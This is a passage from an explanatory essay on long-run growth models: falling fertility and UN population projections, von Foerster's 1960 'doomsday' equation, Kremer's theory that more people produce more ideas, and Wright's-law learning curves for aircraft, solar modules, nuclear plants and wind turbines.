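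Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), a Polish news report on recent research, gives the usual reasons for the second decline. Before industrialisation, up to half of all children died before the age of five. Once most survived, parents no longer needed so many births to raise a family. City life and the growing value of education also led them to have fewer children and spend more on each. Economists also point to women's rising wages, which make time away from paid work more expensive. In England and Wales, women went from having nearly five children on average in the 1870s to fewer than two in the 1930s, while real wages rose.

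In the Malthusian model, higher income raises population growth. The demographic transition reversed this relationship, so a better plough can now raise incomes and shrink the population.

The closest parallel to this in the *Essay* is the educated man who delays marriage because a family would lower his social position. Like a modern couple who stop at two children to pay for university, he isn't afraid of starving. The transition could therefore be called a very strong preventive check, although Malthus expected the check to relax when times were good. His theory had no mechanism by which general prosperity would lead whole populations to have fewer children, and Verhulst's equation doesn't include income.

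Rising income isn't the whole explanation either. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) study 236 countries and territories since 1950 and find that most of the recent fall in fertility has happened in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They think none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to raise a third child and easier to have none, even in countries that aren't yet rich.

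Small changes in behaviour can move the average number of children per woman a long way. Chip.pl repeats the economists' example of 100 women, of whom 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and five have four. The average is 1.8. If 11 more women have none, 13 more have one and nobody has four, the average falls to 1.3, even though about three-quarters of the women have as many children as before.

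### When will world population peak?

The United Nations projects each country's population from the number of people at each age. It moves them forward in time, applying birth and death rates by age and accounting for migration, rather than fitting a curve to total population. This makes forecasts for the next few decades much more reliable, because most of the adults of 2045 are already alive. ReGroup Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article on the UN, notes that in 1984 the UN projected when the eight-billionth person would be born and was right to within a few months.

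The same method explains why the population is still growing even though women now have only about 2.2 children on average, down from four in the mid-1970s and close to the roughly 2.1 needed to replace each generation. Swiaczny points out that unusually large generations are now reaching childbearing age, so births stay high for a while even as families shrink. Longer lives also add to the population.

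The UN's latest projection, from 2024, has world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier. Over the same decade, the UN raised its estimate of the chance of a peak this century from 30% to 80%, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. A new edition was due in 2026, but The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) reports that it has been postponed to 2027, partly because of aid cuts.

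Even the UN's projected peak may be too high. Chip.pl reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, nearly three decades before the UN's date. The forecasts differ mainly over what happens to birth rates that are already low. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find a country-specific downward trend in 219 of their 236 countries, with none levelling off, and expect at most a small rebound. They think humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility already, whereas ReGroup Weekly gives 2036 as the projected date. Their view deserves weight because the UN has recently had to lower its projections, but a forecast for 2056 still depends on the choices of people who are now children.

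A population whose fertility stays below replacement eventually keeps shrinking rather than settling at a ceiling. In Verhulst's equation, any population below the carrying capacity K grows, so a population that falls below K should recover. But Japan's population has been shrinking for well over a decade, and its birth rate hasn't recovered. If women everywhere had 1.3 children on average, each generation would be about 38% smaller than the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would eventually shrink in a geometrical ratio, halving about every 43 years.

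## Was world population heading for a singularity in November 2026?

In 1960 the common fear was overpopulation. World population had just reached three billion and was growing by almost 2% a year, and the growth rate had been rising, with interruptions, for centuries. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to this acceleration. The formula gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

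### The doomsday equation

The authors worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They agreed with Verhulst that crowding slows growth in most species, since fruit flies in a milk bottle compete with one another for food. But people can communicate and form coalitions. A species that cooperates fully is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and the authors suggested that every extra member makes that player stronger. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population:

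(dP/dt)/P = cP^(1/k)

P is population, and c and k are constants to be found from the data. If k is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is

P = C/(D − t)^k

where t is the year, C is another constant, and D is the date at which population becomes infinite, which the authors called "doomsday".

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

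P = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbolic growth with r = 2 described earlier, in which each doubling takes half the time remaining. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

The fraction 0.87 of a year leads to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Another joke was that the equation, run backwards, arrives at a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. A third was that readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and could surely manage three more, but would instead be "squeezed to death."

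TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in the infinity. He wanted to draw attention to population control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold population constant, and calculates that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. (Von Foerster, TIME added, was the father of three.)

The equation can be compared with what happened:

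| Middle of year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the equation predicted fewer people than there were. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* used slightly different estimates and found population still ahead of the curve in 1994. In November 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people.

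Population's actual growth rate fell below the doomsday equation's well before the total did. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, against 1.6% under the equation. In the 1970s both grew by about 1.9%. In the 1980s actual growth slipped to 1.8%, against 2.4% under the equation. Population was more than 10% above the equation's figure by the mid-1970s, and it took nearly two decades to lose that lead. Judged by the totals alone, the equation would still have seemed very accurate in 1990, although population growth had stopped accelerating some twenty years earlier.

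### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues gave a reason for the acceleration but no detailed mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He took the Malthusian model from the previous section and added one assumption, that more people have more ideas.

It rests on a peculiarity of ideas, which economists call nonrivalry. If a farmer eats a loaf, nobody else can eat it, but if he invents a better plough, everyone can copy it. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use all the inventions. With B for the level of technology, as before,

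(dB/dt)/B = gP

where g measures how inventive each person is.

In the Malthusian model, population settles at (B/y\*)^(1/a), where y\* is the income at which births equal deaths and a measures how much crowding hurts. It therefore grows 1/a times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

(dP/dt)/P = (g/a)P

Multiplying both sides by P gives dP/dt = (g/a)P², which is hyperbolic growth with r = 2. This result requires both halves of the model. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially. Its growth rate rises here only because the additional people invent things.

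If the population in the earlier example kept growing by 0.1% a year, it would double in about 700 years. In Kremer's model, growth speeds up as the number of inventors rises, so the population doubles in 500 years and doubles again in the next 250.

The result doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. Kremer considered the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so each one raises technology by a smaller percentage than the last. If a is one-third, the population growth rate then rises with the two-thirds power of population rather than in direct proportion. That makes r about 1.67, still well above 1, so the formula still reaches infinity.

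He tested the model on 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more annual population growth, and a straight-line fit accounted for 92% of the variation. The share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight, which was necessary for statistical reasons. He also considered whether technology might have accelerated independently of population. To match the history, a doubling of technology would have had to make technical progress eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but technical progress did not speed up anything like that much.

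Kremer argued that the number of inventors should matter only in comparisons between places that can't learn from each other. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use anything invented anywhere. For the same reason, he argued, China and India are not the counterexamples they seem to be, though both had huge populations and produced few modern inventions.

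### Regions cut off by the sea

Rising seas created a few such places when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC. The water covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and later cut off small Flinders Island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all five started with similar technology and population density. The larger regions would then have had more inventors, and should have been ahead by about 1500, when Columbus's voyages had restored contact.

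| Region | Area (thousand km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38,430 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7,690 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 68 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs or spear-throwers; bone tools lost |
| Flinders Island | 0.7 | 0 | Inhabitants died out |

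The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculated that the chance of this match would be 1 in 120 if the two were unrelated. The loss of bone tools in Tasmania is especially suggestive because it looks like what might happen when too few people are left to preserve a skill.

But there are only five cases, and a larger area has other advantages. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia pulled ahead partly because it had more plants and animals worth domesticating, and because crops could spread east and west through similar climates. Those advantages would put the Old World first even if the number of inventors made no difference.

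The model also predicts the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. When Kremer set its one free constant to match the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. The constant also had to be several times larger than the one he had estimated from world population. He suggested several causes, including a starting population larger than he had assumed. The isolated regions are therefore decent evidence that larger populations speed up technological progress, but poor evidence for the specific equation that produces a singularity.

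### Later dates for the same event

By the end of the twentieth century, population was clearly falling behind the 1960 curve. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted new curves to data up to 1998. A simple power law put the singularity in 2078. They preferred a formula that adds waves which shorten as the singularity approaches. This formula gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. They found similar dates for world output and stock-market indices.

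We can check the first of these before 2078. With Johansen and Sornette's rounded constants, it implies about 12 billion people in 2026, nearly 50% more than there are.

They knew that the growth rate had peaked around 1970, and interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. On their view, the slowdown is the early part of that change, which is smoothed out as sharp transitions in physics often are. This is a reasonable way to treat infinities in a formula, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because continued acceleration would count as the approach to the singularity and a slowdown as the start of the transition.

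Other fits give later dates. Nielsen, whose hyperbolic curves came up in the first section, gives constants for world population that imply a singularity in about 2045. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 essay by the economist David Roodman, uses the total output of the world economy instead of population, with data going back to 10,000 BC. Roodman included randomness in his equation to allow for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, so it produced a range of possible dates, with 2047 in the middle. He did not expect output to become infinite either, but he thought the result showed that the world economy might be much less stable than its steady growth since 1950 suggests.

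Roodman also warned against reading too much into the recent slowdown, because some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Kremer's paper suggests a reason to treat this one differently. Growth fell below the trend in the fourteenth century because of the Black Death, and in the early seventeenth because of war and the collapse of the Ming dynasty. After each disaster, survivors with enough food could have large families again. The slowdown since 1970 came as incomes rose, and there is no disaster to recover from.

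### How good was the fit?

Von Foerster and colleagues reported a 7% error over two thousand years of history, but this close fit depended on which population estimates they happened to use. Nobody counted the world's population for most of that time. Their equation gives 95 million people in the year 1, while Kremer's main source has 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette start from about 300 million. If just one of the 24 estimates had been 170 million where the equation gave 95 million, the typical error would have risen above 7%.

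Further back, the figures are little better than guesses. Two of the data sets that Kremer reprinted put the population in 4000 BC at 7 million and 86.5 million. J. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian, cautions in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that such estimates often share sources, so their agreement doesn't make them correct.

Kremer partly answered this by arguing that random errors should hide a link between population and growth instead of creating one. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth from that year to the next will look too fast, so a small population will seem to have grown quickly, the opposite of what the model implies. This is right for random errors, but it doesn't help if historians filled the gaps using their own ideas about how population must have grown. Kremer checked his main source for this and thought its compilers' ideas would, if anything, have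 biased the figures against his model.

Estimates of output are even more uncertain, and the early ones depend on population. DeLong took a relationship between population growth and income per head that held from about 1850 to 1950 and applied it to earlier periods for which he had only population figures. Johansen and Sornette used his series, so any agreement between the dates projected from population and output comes partly from his method.

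Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own forecast, and Kremer's figures give much larger ones. On this kind of hyperbola, 1/P falls in a straight line, so two points are enough to find when it reaches zero. A line from the year 1 to the year 1000 gives a singularity in 2788. Ending the line in 1500 moves the date to about 2500, in 1800 to 2219, in 1900 to 2122, and in 1960 to 2077. These lines are cruder than a full fit, but each later observer would have had to move the date earlier by decades or centuries. Recent growth moves the date later, because the time left in von Foerster's equation is roughly 1 divided by the growth rate. Today's growth of just under 0.9% a year would put doomsday more than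 a century from now, and later still if growth continues to slow.

There may also never have been a single accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the history of world output as three exponential growth modes, one each for hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate is constant within each mode and rises when a faster mode takes over. Over a long enough period, a few exponentials in sequence look much like a hyperbola.

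Kremer's account implies that growth rose gradually through the long farming era as population rose, while Hanson's implies that it stayed roughly level, apart from good and bad centuries. In Kremer's main data, population grew by about 0.08% a year from 4000 BC to the year 1, and by about 0.06% a year from then until 1500, when there were far more people to invent things. This favours Hanson. But Kremer compared different periods and found growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600, which favours his own account. If the population in 4000 BC was nearer 86 million than seven million, growth from then to the year 1 was very slow, and the first comparison also favours Kremer. The data are too poor to show which account is right.

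Ben Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the evidence for smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution is weak, and that a few separate jumps explain the record about as well. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that the industrial era has been far shorter than the eras before it, with far faster growth, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth.

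Separate modes don't rule out another acceleration. Hanson (2000) noted that each new mode had grown about a hundred times as fast as the one before, and took this as a weak hint that the next might double output in days. The hint is very weak, because it rests on only two transitions. And a forecaster who believes in modes can't find a date by extending a curve, because the past growth of one mode doesn't show when the next will begin.

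Even a perfect fit to population totals wouldn't reveal the cause, because different explanations can produce the same hyperbola. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives it without relying on inventors, by treating reproduction as an interaction between pairs. The number of possible pairs rises with the square of the population, so in this model births do too. This is unconvincing as biology, because people don't have children with everyone they could meet, and doubling a country's population roughly doubles its number of couples. Von Foerster and colleagues had already considered the advantage of having more mates to choose from, but thought competition more than cancelled it in other species.

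### The missing births

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, but people can't have children that fast. His fuller model gives population growth a maximum rate, so growth can't stay hyperbolic. As population rises, technology improves faster and faster, until births can no longer keep pace and income per head starts to climb. If richer people still had more children, population would go on growing at about its maximum rate, which is fast but only exponential. Kremer added the observation that people above a certain income have fewer children, so in his model population growth peaks and then declines.

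The fuller model matches what happened, but he published it in 1993, more than twenty years after the peak. It can therefore explain the slowdown, but it did not predict it.

The maximum rate of human population growth would alone have kept population from following the doomsday equation. By 1991 the equation required world population to grow 2.8% a year, the rate Malthus had found in an almost empty America. By 2002 it required 4%, slightly more than Kenya managed around 1980, when its population was among the fastest-growing in the world. By May 2025 population would have had to double in nine months, the length of one pregnancy, which would have taken at least one baby for every person alive, including men and children. Bellina and colleagues point out that the infinity appears only when growth is treated as continuous, with newborns adding to it immediately. If growth happens in steps,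 however fast, population is still finite after any number of them. The human step is a generation of 25 or 30 years, and cooperation has not made it much shorter.

Growth began to slow long before it reached these limits. Much of the earlier acceleration had come from falling deaths rather than larger families, according to a Hungarian news article, Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). That source of growth was bound to weaken, because once nearly all children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent. Parents then chose to have smaller families, in the demographic transition described in the previous section.

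The birth rate has fallen by almost exactly as much as von Foerster asked for when he proposed a "peoplo-stat" to control population. IBTimes UK puts today's rate at slightly under half its 1960 level. Some governments pushed hard to lower it, China most of all, but in most of the world nobody set the level, and in many countries it has fallen below replacement.

He was right that food would keep up with population. Kremer's claim that more people produce more ideas may well be true too, and better technology has continued to raise incomes. But by 1970, in the world as a whole, parents were no longer having more children as they grew richer, so world population was no longer on course for a singularity. The acceleration needed those additional children because only more people could supply more inventors, unless something else could do the inventing, as some writers now expect of AI.

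## Why do costs fall with experience?

Kremer linked technical progress to the number of people alive, but engineers often link it to the number of units a factory has made, which is easier to count. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study which found that each time a plant doubled the total number of aeroplanes it had built of one model, the cost of the next one fell by about 20%.

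Wright's law, also called the learning curve, turns this into a formula. With x for the number of units made so far and c₁ for the cost of the first,

cost = c₁x^(−b)

Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). This fraction is called the learning rate, and Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Engineers also use the formula for products that hardly exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion power plants.

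Suppose the first aeroplane costs $1 million and the cost falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. The second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $107,000. Each cut requires doubling the total, so the first takes one extra aeroplane and the tenth takes 512.

In a factory with constant output, each 20% cut in cost also takes twice as long as the one before. If cost falls by 20% between year 10 and year 20, the next 20% cut takes until year 40 and the one after that until year 80. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the number of units a dollar buys, r is 1 − 1/b, or about −2.1. That is higher than the −9.5 for the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, but far below the 1 needed for exponential growth.

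### How a power law becomes an exponential

Many costs have nevertheless fallen exponentially for decades. The best-known case is the computer chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and the cost of each transistor fell accordingly. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage a year.

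Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 how Wright's law can produce Moore's. Suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost = c₁(x₀e^(gt))^(−b) = c₁x₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

Cost now falls exponentially with time, at the rate bg. Each doubling of output still cuts cost by the same percentage, but the doublings happen at regular intervals because the factories keep expanding.

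If output grows 40% a year, cumulative output eventually grows 40% a year too. A learning rate of 20% then multiplies cost by 1.4^(−0.32), or about 0.90, each year, so cost falls about 10% a year and halves every 6.4 years.

If annual output then levels off, learning continues, but each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. Cost falls by 7.8% in the first year of constant output, 4% in the fifth, 2.4% in the tenth and 1.4% in the twentieth. The next halving of cost takes 27 years instead of 6.4, and the one after that takes about 230.

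Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, measured growth in output and the fall in cost for 51 products. Some of their results, converted to annual percentages, are:

| Product | Growth of cumulative output per year | Fall in cost per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 39% | 44% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 11% | 23% |
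| Wind turbines | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| Beer | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 2% | 83% |

Transistors improved so fast partly because their learning rate was high and partly because manufacturers increased cumulative output by 79% a year. With the same learning rate and aluminium's 10%, the cost of a transistor would have fallen by about 8% a year. (The figure for milk measures performance instead of cost, and its learning rate is too high to believe, for reasons that come up below.)

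### Why improvements get harder to find

Wright's formula describes how costs fall as cumulative output grows, but doesn't explain why. One cause is practice. Psychologists have found similar power laws in people who roll cigars or read upside-down text, even though their equipment didn't change. As a factory produces more, it also buys better machines and improves its organisation. Its sales can pay for research too, as Atouife and Jenkins (2026) note of the solar industry in *The structure of technological learning*. Wright's formula uses cumulative output as a proxy for all of these causes.

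The causes are hard to separate, as studies of the Liberty ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War show. In 1965 Leonard Rapping credited the fall in labour per ship mostly to learning. In 2001 Peter Thompson, using better data on the yards' equipment, found that much of the gain came from investment and that Rapping's estimate of learning was far too high. An earlier study had found that the speed of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered too.

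None of this explains why the result should be a power law. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation based on trial and error. Start with a product that has a single part, whose cost lies somewhere between 0 and 1. An engineer proposes a new version at random and keeps it only if it is cheaper. If the present cost is c, the chance that a random proposal beats it is also c, and a successful proposal cuts the cost by half on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

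dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

where t counts attempts. In the long run, the solution falls in proportion to 1/t. Successful changes keep cutting the cost by the same percentage, but they get rarer as the cost falls, so each halving takes twice as many attempts as the last. If engineers make one attempt per unit produced, this is Wright's law with a learning rate of 50%.

Real learning rates are usually lower, which in the model is because parts depend on one another. For example, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt may require a different floor plan and different packaging. Suppose every change affects d parts at once, and the engineer keeps it only if their combined cost falls. The chance of success is then proportional to c^d, and b equals 1/d. With three connected parts, b is one-third and the learning rate is about 21%, close to Wright's figure. When the cost of such a product has fallen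 to a tenth of its starting level, a change is a thousandth as likely to succeed as it was at first.

In this model, the long-run learning rate depends on how many other parts each change disturbs, not on the total number of parts. If one part is connected to many others, the other parts get cheaper until that part accounts for most of the cost, much as one slow enzyme can limit a bacterium's growth. The total cost then falls in occasional large drops with long gaps between them.

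The model explains why a power law might arise, but it is weak at explaining any particular learning rate. The full formula for b is 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and γ is hard to measure before the improvements have happened. The model also assumes that engineers choose changes at random, which they don't. Its most useful prediction is that designs with loosely connected parts should improve faster, which firms could consider before building anything.

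### How good are the forecasts?

A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many past costs, so a better test is whether it predicts costs that weren't used to fit it. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 62 series of costs and output, each between 10 and 39 years long. For each series, they fitted six formulas to the data from before a past date and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as good. A formula combining the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that they left it out of the final comparison.

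Sahal's result explains the near tie between Wright's law, which uses data on output, and Moore's law, which uses only the date. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every series, which makes the two laws almost impossible to tell apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found much the same with their 51 products, even though they gave Wright's law the actual future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

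Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. In the simplest version of the model, a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes in cost, has an expected squared error of

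K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster. With five years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, it is four times as large as the first.

They tested this on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula implies, but were larger than its simplest version predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted and actual ranges of error matched well. At the longest horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

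The cost of solar modules falls by about 12% a year on average, with shocks of about 15% a year. With 40 years of data and a modest allowance for runs of good and bad years, the middle forecast is that modules in ten years will cost 30% of what they do now. The 95% range runs from about 8% of the present cost to slightly more than 100%, so a 90% fall would be unsurprising and no fall at all is just about possible.

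Solar prices have since fallen slightly faster than their earlier trend. Farmer and Lafond give a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013 and an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980. Extending that trend gives about 29 cents in 2023, but the actual price was 26 cents (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). Forecasts for other energy technologies have also been too cautious at times. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six of them in which both expert forecasts and formulas underestimated how fast costs would fall.

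These successes come from a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, American maize and nuclear electricity. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues point out that most of their series came from published studies of learning curves, where researchers had presumably chosen products that had one. A forecaster doesn't know which group a new technology will end up in. The tests therefore support cost forecasts for products that are already getting cheaper, over ten or twenty years and with a wide margin of error.

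### Does production lower costs, or do lower costs raise production?

Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that experience lowers costs. Suppose that better materials from other industries cut a product's cost by 10% a year, and that lower prices and rising incomes raise its output by 40% a year. The data would follow the same learning curve worked out above, with a learning rate of 20%, even though experience had no effect on the cost. A government that paid for extra output to make the product cheaper would waste its money.

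Milk is a real example of the problem. Its cumulative output grew by only 0.7% a year, a rate at which it would take about a century to double. Performance still improved by 2% a year, presumably because of better breeding and feed. Fitting Wright's law attributes all of this improvement to the small growth in cumulative output, which gives a learning rate of 83%.

To test whether experience lowers costs, researchers need output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost, and that doesn't grow so smoothly that its effect can't be distinguished from the effect of time. American weapons production in the Second World War met both conditions, because orders depended much more on the fighting than on prices, and output shot up, levelled off and then fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses this as a natural experiment.

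One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour per car fell more or less continuously. If large monthly output had been the main reason for the savings, labour per car should have risen when output fell. But an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed.

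The researchers collected 152 monthly series on labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle, the costs of more than 500 military products, and price indices for War Department contracts. They then estimated how much of the fall in cost went with cumulative output, and how much with time alone:

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
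| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost of military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time mattered about equally overall, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Extra production did make weapons cheaper, but a simple learning curve would have overstated the effect by more than half for military products and contracts. Monthly output made almost no difference once experience and time were included in the calculation.

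The results for labour are fairly robust, but those for contracts are fragile. If each category of contract is given its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the estimate is then too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The study also has no data on research into individual products. Military research grew very fast during the war, so it may account for some of the gains attributed to experience or time. American factories also mostly built large numbers of fixed designs, whereas makers of solar panels or chips keep changing theirs, which could make experience either more or less important.

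### Solar modules and nuclear plants

Solar cells and nuclear power reached the market at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956. That year a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Solar cells had their first practical use two years later, on the Vanguard I satellite. By 2013 the price of a watt had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had meanwhile doubled or tripled. For decades, experts had forecast American nuclear costs at roughly a third of what they turned out to be.

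Atouife and Jenkins note that nuclear costs have risen worldwide, but that South Korea seems to have achieved some learning. The usual explanation is that a solar factory makes millions of nearly identical modules, whereas a nuclear plant is a huge construction project. Many countries built only a few reactors to each design, and changed the design or the safety rules during construction. South Korea repeated a few standard designs. Nuclear plants also fit McNerney's model, at least loosely, because a change to one safety system affects many others.

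Solar modules now cost less than the rest of a solar farm. In 2023 they cost about $260 per kilowatt, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, while everything else needed to build the farm cost between $300 and $900, depending on the country. These other costs have also been falling by about 12% a year.

The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the cost of installing them hasn't fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines get harder to install as they get bigger, which offsets what installers learn from experience. If only the turbines keep getting cheaper, the total cost must eventually level off. They expect wind electricity to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, close to a floor of about $35, so less than a fifth of the cost could still fall after that.

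For solar electricity, the same paper forecasts a cost of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the exponential fall continues, as in Moore's law. But at present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment must slow before then. With that slowdown, Wright's law gives a higher cost of $12 to $15. The margin of error is much larger than this difference, so even the actual cost in 2050 may not show which law is better.

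Forecasting the cost of a newer technology also requires deciding whose experience to count. Atouife and Jenkins study electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Of the two main types, one relies on nickel and the other on platinum and iridium. If both share a single learning curve, the second type should get cheaper as factories build more of the first, even if nobody builds the second. If each has its own curve, or if Chinese and Western factories don't learn from each other, the world has to build far more machines to reach the same cost. Wright's formula doesn't specify which experience to count, and the choice changes the forecasts enough to affect which policies look sensible.

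### Can cheaper products keep the fall going?

When lower costs raise output and output in turn lowers costs, the two effects form a feedback loop. Suppose that a 1% cut in price raises annual sales by ε%, a number that economists call the elasticity of demand. If price follows cost, annual sales are proportional to cost^(−ε). Since cost is proportional to x^(−b), cumulative output grows according to

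dx/dt = kx^(bε)

This is the growth equation from the first section, with r equal to bε. At a learning rate of 20%, an elasticity of 1 gives an r of only 0.32. Output and savings still increase each other, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth is exponential when the elasticity is about 3.1, and hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity, when it is higher.

An elasticity as high as 3.1 can't last, because customers would have to spend more on the product every time it got cheaper. In the earlier example, output grows 40% a year while cost falls 10%, so total spending rises by about 26% a year. It doubles every three years and is almost ten times as high after a decade. A new product can manage this while it replaces an old one, as solar power is now replacing coal and gas. Once it has taken over the market, the only further growth comes from new uses or from customers getting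 richer. (Robots that build robots would be a different case, because each one sold could add to the capacity to make more.)

Even while output grows exponentially, costs fall by a constant percentage per year, bg. For progress to speed up, either the growth rate of output or b must rise, and the forecasting tests give no general reason to expect either. Farmer and Lafond mention studies of computing over long periods that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. But a single learning curve can't explain that acceleration, which would have to come from faster growth in output, new kinds of machine with their own learning curves, or more research.

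## How long can invested money compound?

A manufacturer who wants to double output usually has to raise money first, and the people who supply it expect a return. If they spend the return, their capital stays the same size. If they invest it again, it earns a return of its own. At a yearly interest rate i, a sum P that its owner leaves alone for n years becomes

P(1 + i)^n

This is exponential growth, with k equal to ln(1 + i). At 5% interest the sum doubles every 14.2 years.

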